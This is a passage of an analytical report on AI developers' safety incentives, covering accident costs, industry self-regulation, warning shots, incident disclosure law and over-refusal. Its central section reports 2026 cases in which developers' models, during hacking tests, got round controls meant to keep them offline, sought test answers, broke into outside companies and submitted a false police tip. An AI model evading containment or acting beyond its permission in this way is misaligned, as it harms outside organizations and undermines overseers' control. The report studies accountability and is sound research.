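| Costs five equal developers $1 billion in total | $200 million | $12 million | No |
| Costs the careless developer $200 million in damages and $900 million in profit, of which rivals gain $800 million | $1.1 billion | $66 million | Yes |

With the blame shared equally, a developer would run the tests only if an accident cost the industry more than about $4.2 billion.

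In the last row, damages cover the victims' harm, so the accident costs society that $200 million plus the $100 million in lost profit that nobody else gains. The tests are then worth 6% of $300 million, or $18 million, to society. They cost society at least $20 million in staff and computing (the other $30 million of their price was business lost to rivals, which is also a transfer). By this calculation, the developer is slightly more careful than is best for society. That is a small problem, and it isn't one if the same tests also make a catastrophe less likely.

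Spillovers also affect whether developers share safety methods. A developer has a reason to share them if blame for a rival's accident will spread to it, but a reason to keep them to itself if it will gain the rival's customers instead.

Cruise's case was mostly one in which rivals gain. Each company held its own permit, so the DMV could stop one without stopping the other, and passengers had an obvious alternative. The case also resembles the version of Han and colleagues' race model in which the careful developer continues and wins the prize, so a smaller risk of a setback is enough to favour safety.

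Developers of chatbots and AI agents, by contrast, usually have no permit for a regulator to suspend, because most AI applications need little or no official approval. After a serious accident, a government may do nothing, or it may pass new rules that burden every developer and not only the one responsible.

### How industries have policed themselves

Shared blame gives an industry a reason to organize. In the example with five developers, if all of them run the tests, nobody loses business to a faster rival, so each pays only $20 million. Each also avoids a fifth of the losses from all five developers' accidents, which saves it $60 million on average and leaves it $40 million better off. But any one of them could skip the tests, save $50 million in costs and lost business, and bear only $12 million of the extra risk. The developers therefore need a way to hold one another to an agreement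 to test.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every American company with a nuclear plant, because the public and the government might turn against nuclear power in general. Before the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' shared fate.

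INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at a private meeting how they compare with their peers. According to Rees, embarrassment in front of those peers became a strong reason to improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The government had also tightened its rules, so INPO was not solely responsible for the drop.

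Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a harsh assessment of its leadership, and top executives left. Mutual inspection seems to have depended on a regulator that could close a plant.

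The chemical industry took a softer approach. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the American programme required no outside inspections and had no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

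Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the members' toxic emissions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

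However, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents rather than emissions. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that taking part in Responsible Care made accidents at a plant about 70% less likely. One possible explanation is that explosions and leaks hurt a company's own staff and equipment, while much of the damage from routine pollution falls on neighbours.

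AI developers would find INPO's model harder to copy. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so they could let a neighbour's engineers into the plant without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would probably need an independent inspector. But only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so it is easier to notice when one breaks an agreement.

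### Would a limited disaster bring restraint?

A warning shot is a visible, limited disaster that reveals the danger of a much larger one. Many people expect that a warning shot would lead governments to regulate AI and developers to slow down. The responses to Three Mile Island and Bhopal give this view some support. Nuclear companies agreed to inspections within a year of Three Mile Island. After Bhopal, the US Congress passed a law in 1986 that made factories publish their toxic emissions, which produced the data that King and Lenox later used.

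*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot would have this effect on a race to artificial general intelligence only if it changed the developers' payoffs. Suppose a successful system is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other developer. Deploying costs 30, the system works with probability 0.9, and if it fails, each developer loses 500. The developer that deploys first can expect to gain 10 (90 − 50 − 30). A developer that waits while its rival deploys can expect to lose 50, so going first is better by 60.

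Because of a warning shot, both developers now believe that each would lose 1,500 if a failure occurred. The first to deploy expects to lose 90, and the one that waits expects to lose 150. Going first is still better by 60, even though its expected payoff is now negative.

The warning can even speed up the race if each developer trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would work with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. Before the warning, it sees going first as better by 110, partly because this prevents the rival from deploying a more dangerous system. After the warning, this advantage rises to 210, because a developer that fears a catastrophe more has a stronger reason to want to be the one in control.

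These results assume that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. If neither deploys, both get 0. Before the warning, a developer whose rival held back could expect 10 from deploying, so it would deploy. After the warning, it would expect to lose 90, so it would hold back too. The warning makes mutual restraint possible for developers that trust each other to wait. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly concludes that restraint can be stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* objects that this describes a choice made before the race begins, and that developers already in a race will assume their rivals are going ahead. So whether a warning shot helps may depend on whether developers can check that their rivals have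 stopped.

A warning shot might also show developers that their systems are less reliable than they thought. In the example, going first stops being worthwhile once the chance of success falls below 30%, because the expected prize no longer covers the cost of deployment. An accident would have to reduce a developer's confidence sharply, from 90% to below 30%, but this would slow the developer even if its rival went ahead.

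The paper accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to penalize developers for unsafe deployment or make them share the prize. The utilities' response to Three Mile Island was partly a change of this kind, since badly run plants then faced criticism from other utilities as well as the regulator. The remaining disagreement is over whether a warning shot would lead governments to act this way.

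Politicians may not step in after an AI accident. People may disagree about what the accident proves, and rivals have an interest in blaming the developer rather than the technology. Much of the reaction to the Cruise crash blamed Cruise, and within two years California's robotaxis were covering about ten times as much distance with passengers as before. The crash injured one pedestrian, far less harm than a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, but even after a disaster, lawmakers may act only on its most visible cause. Campaigners who count on a disaster to persuade people may also neglect to prepare laws, and then have little to propose while the public is paying attention.

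An accident can be useful even if it doesn't change politics, because it gives engineers a real failure to study. Air accident investigators have made flying safer this way for decades. Koopman could trace the Cruise crash in steps of a fraction of a second because Cruise had published redacted versions of its outside investigators' reports. The lessons, such as not moving a car after a collision until someone has located every pedestrian, apply to any robotaxi company.

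Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that society may be unable to agree on a response to AI risk until it has had a clear warning. But if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to provide that warning. Customers, courts and regulators that punish every minor accident could then lead the public to believe that AI is under control until there is a failure too large to recover from.

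## What happened to developers after their models broke into outside systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their AI models had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. None of the four had meant to attack a real target. Once the facts were public, it was clear whose model was responsible, so these cases are a good test of whether customers, investors, courts and governments punish a developer for a serious failure that falls short of a catastrophe.

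### What the companies reported

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for the answers to a test they were taking. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

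Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models broke into three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment of an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

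On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and corrected its July description of the incidents as mainly operational failures. It concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

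Meta's case became public on August 5, when the company confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information from them. Both cases happened in tests by Irregular.

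The last disclosure, on October 9, concerned less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

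One of these incidents still upset the people it affected. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police responded that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

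### Pressure from outside

Some of the consequences came from other people, and some were the companies' own decisions. The table sets out the main ones.

| Developer | Pressure from outside | The company's own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Demands for more information, and a lawsuit by eight states that partly concerns AI agents | Paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, extended its monitoring |
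| Anthropic | A public rebuke from the Philadelphia police | Paused tests and some training, set rules for outside testers, cut live internet access in its internal evaluations |
| Meta | Questions from a US senator, who also called for federal rules | Promised a full account |
| Google | Criticism for keeping quiet | Unclear |

US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on August 7 to ask when Meta had noticed the break-in, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether its models had done anything similar before. The deadline for a reply was September 7. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it carries no fine and does not stop the company from selling a product.

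Blunt Rochester also called for federal standards for testing, containing and disclosing the behaviour of advanced models, and treated Meta's break-in as part of a pattern that included OpenAI and Anthropic. If Congress set such standards, every developer would have to follow them. This kind of spillover, where one developer's accident has consequences for all of them, weakens each developer's own reason to be careful.

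OpenAI mostly faced demands for information. Within three days of its disclosure, people in the industry were asking for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face then published a detailed report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. It had promised from the start to share more when its investigation ended, so it is hard to tell how much the criticism contributed to the report's release.

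Courts may eventually impose a larger penalty. The eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI partly concerns AI agents, but it covers so many other complaints that even a large award would not show what the Hugging Face break-in had cost.

Hugging Face itself was friendlier to OpenAI. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets security teams use its models. It is unclear whether OpenAI also paid compensation. The two companies work in the same industry and have reasons to stay on good terms that a stranger harmed by an AI system would not have.

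### Why customers had little reason to leave

It is not known whether any of the four companies lost customers or revenue because of the break-ins, but there are reasons to expect only small losses. The victims were outsiders, so the average ChatGPT or Claude user suffered no harm and may not have noticed. The models had also been running without some of the safeguards used in public versions, so customers could reasonably think the product they used was safer than the one in the news.

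Customers who wanted to punish a developer would also have had trouble finding a better one. Users who boycotted ChatGPT in early 2026 could switch to Claude. By late September, though, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all confirmed break-ins by their own models, so a customer who left OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face would have found similar failures at its main competitors. Developers are unlikely to lose much business to each other when they all fail in similar ways within a few months.

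A government can hurt a developer much faster, as happened earlier in the summer. On June 12 the White House barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass their security features. Anthropic said it could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how losing access frustrated businesses.

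Anthropic's newest products went off the market at once over a possible weakness in its safeguards, but the company kept its products on sale when it disclosed actual break-ins seven weeks later. This may be because the weakness concerned the public versions of the models, while the break-ins happened in tests without the usual safeguards. Still, the penalty bore little relation to the harm done. The June suspension also makes it harder to measure any loss of customers from the break-ins, because some may have left over the suspension.

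### What the companies changed themselves

The developers' largest known loss from the incidents was time, and they mostly imposed the delays on themselves. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work and described the effect as "significant cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure.

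Anthropic also slowed down. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company briefly paused its internal cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also stopped outside testers from running such tests on unreleased models until they agreed to new rules. They had to confirm that a test was sealed off from the internet, tell the model exactly what it was allowed to attack, and monitor it continuously. By August 31, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing or pausing some work but that neither was stopping.

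OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same summer, so each probably lost less ground than if it had paused alone. It is unclear whether Meta or Google paused anything.

Not every change resulted from the incidents. In April, before any of the incidents became public, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was finding problems faster than it could fix them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release. These decisions suggest that a developer may commit substantial resources to safety before outsiders punish it, particularly when it thinks its own systems are in danger.

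OpenAI had the same motive after the break-in. Its models had caused an outage in part of its research infrastructure and later gained full control of a research cluster, so it would have needed to fix the problem even if nobody outside the company had heard of it. Like the chemical companies with accidents at their own plants, developers may be quick to contain models that attack their own computers, but that is less reassuring about models that harm only other people.

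Prevention might have cost OpenAI much less than the pause. The company already used software to monitor its models' reasoning in much of its training, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The cost of this safety measure (C in the earlier comparison) was probably small, and the measure would have paid for itself. OpenAI seems to have misjudged the danger in its test environment, where one of its teams had seen unauthorized internet access as early as May. A heavier penalty would have helped only if it had made the company look harder for gaps in its safeguards.

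### Did the changes make the models safer?

Most of the new measures make it harder for a badly behaved model to reach the outside world, but do not by themselves make it behave better. Anthropic tested how its models behave by recreating some features of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

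This is an improvement, but 30% is still a high rate for an action that would harm a real organization. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the rate could differ in a real network. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the bad reasoning in the Mythos 5 case. It suspects that better training environments explain the lower rates. Some of its work on those environments began before the incidents, so the improvement can't be credited to public pressure alone.

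The October report prompted Anthropic to go further and cut live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The UK AI Security Institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Offline tests prevent accidents like these, but they may reveal less about how a model behaves online. Anthropic had acknowledged this in July, when it called for a wider discussion of how to make tests both realistic and safe.

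### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, six weeks after its October report. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest such sale on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The price fell below $83 within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). On December 4 it was about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

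Investors could read about all of Anthropic's incidents before they bought, and they clearly didn't think the incidents had ruined the company. But even at a high price, the company could be worth less than it would have been without the break-ins. A loss of $10 billion, for example, would be less than 0.6% of $1.75 trillion, and nobody could detect it in a share price that moved 17% in a day.

An event study can't establish whether the break-ins lowered developers' market value, because Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when it made its disclosures. Their first market price already included whatever investors thought about the disclosures. Meta and Google's parent company were listed, but they are so large that the effect of a break-in at a few outside companies would be difficult to detect among everything else that moved their share prices.

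The risk section of a company's prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of new shares, is limited evidence of an accident's consequences. Companies list many risks there, partly to protect themselves from later claims that they misled investors, and they seldom estimate what each one would cost. A warning that a model might attack outsiders would show that the company's lawyers took the possibility seriously, but not how many customers had left or how much a delayed training run had cost.

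The bad publicity may even have helped developers commercially. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was marketing. One of the firm's analysts, Chirag Mehta, joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins when OpenAI had only one. Admitting that a model can hack real businesses also shows potential customers how capable it is. In its first announcement, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models. There is no evidence that the incidents raised sales, but their net effect on revenue could have been positive, negative or close to zero.

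To measure how the incidents affected these companies, researchers would need to know how the companies would have done without them. Researchers could normally compare affected companies with similar ones that had no accident, but here four of the largest developers had similar failures within a few months. Demand for AI was growing and new models kept appearing, so rising revenue would be weak evidence that the incidents did no harm. Researchers could learn more from the reasons business customers gave for cancelling or not signing contracts and from the length of each training delay, but companies rarely publish either.

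### Did one disclosure lead to others?

OpenAI's disclosure almost certainly led to Anthropic's. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited it as the reason. It examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, some as early as April. The two victims it was initially able to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have discovered these cases much later or not at all.

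The link to Meta and Google is less certain. Meta confirmed its case six days after Anthropic published its findings and urged other developers to do similar reviews. But Meta and Anthropic had both used Irregular, which told Reuters that Meta's incident came from the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026)). Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, and Irregular began its own investigation. Meta may therefore have heard about its case from Irregular, rather than searching its records because Anthropic had done so.

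Meta also disclosed much less. Huo (2026) called the company's statement brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

Google's case is even weaker evidence. The incidents took place in May, and the public learned of them from a newspaper in September. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accused Google of keeping quiet for months. If that is right, Google stayed silent even after three rivals had spoken publicly about similar failures.

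Anthropic found the fourth case in August while collecting material for a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of test records. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The scan also found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it could detect such events. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to confidential information for an initial eight weeks, so it can check the company's explanation as well as its count of cases.

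Some companies gave up more than others by speaking out. Hugging Face had already detected and announced its break-in when OpenAI came forward, and might have traced it to OpenAI even if OpenAI had said nothing. Anthropic told two organizations about attacks they had not noticed, which exposed it to criticism and possible claims for damages that it might otherwise have avoided.

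## Why developers may hide failures instead of preventing them

Customers, courts and regulators can punish only the failures they learn about. A developer can therefore avoid punishment by preventing failures or by hiding them, and hiding is sometimes cheaper.

### When hiding costs less than safety

In the earlier example, tests that cost $50 million lower the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 4%, and an accident costs the developer $1 billion. This assumes that everyone finds out about the accident. If outsiders discover it only with probability d, the tests pay when

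(p₀ − p₁) × d × L > C.

The expected saving is now $60 million × d, so the tests pay only if d is above 83%.

A developer can also lower d on purpose. Suppose every accident would normally be discovered, but spending $10 million on confidential settlements and careful wording cuts the chance of discovery to 40% (these figures are invented too). An accident then costs the developer $10 million plus 40% of $1 billion, or $410 million on average. The tests save 6% of that, about $25 million, which is half their price, so a developer that can hide accidents this way no longer has a financial reason to prevent them.

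A penalty for concealment can restore that reason. If hiding costs K, and a developer that outsiders catch pays an extra penalty F, a hidden accident costs K + d(L + F) on average. Reporting is cheaper when

F > ((1 − d)L − K) / d,

which comes to $1.475 billion here. The table shows the developer's total expected cost in millions of dollars, including the tests.

| Developer's choice | No penalty for hiding | Penalty of $1.2 billion | Penalty of $1.5 billion |
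|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the tests, report accidents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run the tests, report accidents | 90 | 90 | **90** |
| Skip the tests, hide accidents | **41** | 89 | 101 |
| Run the tests, hide accidents | 66.4 | **85.6** | 90.4 |

With no penalty, the developer's cheapest choice is to skip the tests and hide any accidents. With a penalty of $1.2 billion, it runs the tests but still hides the remaining accidents, so nobody else can learn from them. It both runs the tests and discloses accidents only when the penalty exceeds $1.475 billion.

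Better detection lowers the penalty needed. If outsiders discovered 80% of hidden accidents instead of 40%, a penalty of about $240 million would be enough. Fines like Cruise's $2.1 million would make almost no difference at either detection rate, though Cruise also lost its permits.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must describe in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission their material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether these filings covered the kinds of harm that the companies' AI went on to cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and people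 checked samples of the results. The researchers could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

In 950 of these cases, or 50%, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only in the next filing. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents.

The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings had mentioned the first type of risk but not the second. One would expect this if companies disclose their private loss and leave out the rest of the social loss. Disclosure has improved,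 however, with the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

A missing risk doesn't prove that a company hid anything, because one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. The databases rely on news coverage, so the study misses failures that companies kept secret. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

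### Warnings that tell a rival it is behind

A developer may keep quiet about a danger even if nobody would blame it for that danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own model, such as an ability to find serious flaws in widely used software. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can fix the flaws. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.

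In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if a danger is confirmed, because rushing becomes riskier. After a warning, the rival therefore gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Among laboratories that find a danger, 70% are advanced, so if they all had to report it, the rival would always speed up.

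When reporting is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others. If a rival speeds up, their payoff falls by 3, compared with 1 for the others, because their lead is more valuable. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that most warnings would come from laboratories that were not worth speeding up to catch. The rival therefore responds to only some warnings. When a laboratory gains 4 from reporting, before subtracting its own costs, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger warn about it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

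A subsidy for reporting leads to more warnings, but it also makes the rival respond to more of them. The table gives Ding's results for different subsidies, in the same arbitrary units. The last column compares the chance of an accident with the chance when nobody can issue warnings.

| Subsidy | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
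|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

In this model, warnings issued without a subsidy always make an accident less likely. An accident would hurt the laboratory too, so it accepts the drawbacks of a warning only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A large subsidy can lead it to issue warnings that do more harm than good.

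A confidential channel lets a laboratory alert defenders without telling its rival. In the example, a confidential alert protects fewer systems than a public warning, but a subsidy combined with the channel reduces accident risk more than six times as much as the same subsidy alone. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so through the channel. The rival holds back because, if it often chased public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report privately.

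Ding opens with a real case from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Anthropic also published results showing directly how capable the model was, and Ding says public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Ding's model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, a warning would discourage the rival.

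### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In Ding's model, the rival never doubts the danger because the evidence is verifiable. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, is about warnings that may look like attempts to slow a competitor down. In its model, two laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

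An example with invented numbers shows how much suspicion can weaken a warning. Suppose a rival puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and an honest laboratory would warn in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. If the rival believes the laboratory is honest, a warning raises its estimate to 50%. If it suspects the laboratory would also warn in 60% of safe cases to gain time, and still in 90% of dangerous ones, the same warning raises its estimate to only 14%.

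In the ICML model, a laboratory that selects evidence to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in everything it and its rival share. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. Even with good evidence, a near miss that should stop both laboratories may not stop either, because each acts only when the risk passes some threshold and sets that threshold too high for fear of losing its place in the race.

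### What the law requires developers to report

Governments can require developers to report failures. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries and identified seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who reports to whom, which kinds of incident count, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reports are anonymous, and what happens after a report. They cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key.

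The main American rules for advanced AI are *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

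| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed or used in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
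| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

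The Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A separate reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed its rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Both states count an incident as reportable only if it involves death or injury from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Most of the 2026 break-ins probably would not have qualified. The European code explicitly includes cyberattacks, so it comes closer to covering them.

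California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, which gives developers some reason not to look. Anthropic found its own cases only by searching its records. New York's period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, but this rule doesn't oblige it to search either. The European code, however, directs developers to track incidents actively, including through police reports, news and social media.

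In the example above, California's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $400,000 to the average cost of hiding an accident. The largest EU fine for a company with OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, which is enough to deter concealment if outsiders discover 80% of hidden accidents but not if they discover 40%. California may deter concealment more by protecting safety staff who report dangers than by fining their employers, because these reports make discovery more likely.

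Both states keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymized annual summaries. A developer can therefore report an incident without alerting its customers or rivals, much as it could through Ding's confidential channel. But defenders who could act on the information will benefit only if officials pass it on.

### Encouraging reports without excusing failures

A government could also encourage reports by promising leniency. Suppose a developer that reports an accident promptly bears only $400 million of the usual $1 billion loss. Reporting is then slightly cheaper than hiding, even without a penalty for concealment. But the tests now save only 6% of $400 million, or $24 million, so the developer skips them and reports the accidents that follow.

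Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer information. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

American aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have also been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs this system and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than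 two million reports, some with information not available anywhere else.

This kind of protection suits near misses because nobody has suffered a loss that the developer should pay for. Near misses are also far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Yet the American AI laws cover hardly any near misses, and the European code calls for data on them only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

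Copying the aviation reporting system may be difficult. NASA runs a similar one for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim think AI developers may also be reluctant to take part, because they compete intensely and already share little about their models. A laboratory that reports what its model almost did may reveal to rivals how far ahead it is, a risk airlines don't face when a pilot reports a near collision.

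## Penalties for being too cautious

A developer can also lose money and goodwill by being careful. A chatbot that refuses harmless questions annoys its users, a late release gives rivals time to catch up, and a government may object to the limits a developer sets on its model. These losses give developers a reason to loosen their safeguards, which counters the pressure from accidents to tighten them.

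### Losses on both sides

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A question about how a virus spreads could come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and a safety filter usually has only the text to tell them apart. If the developer makes the filter stricter, it blocks more attackers but also more students.

Stricter filtering pays when

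(p₀ − p₁) × L > (r₁ − r₀) × v.

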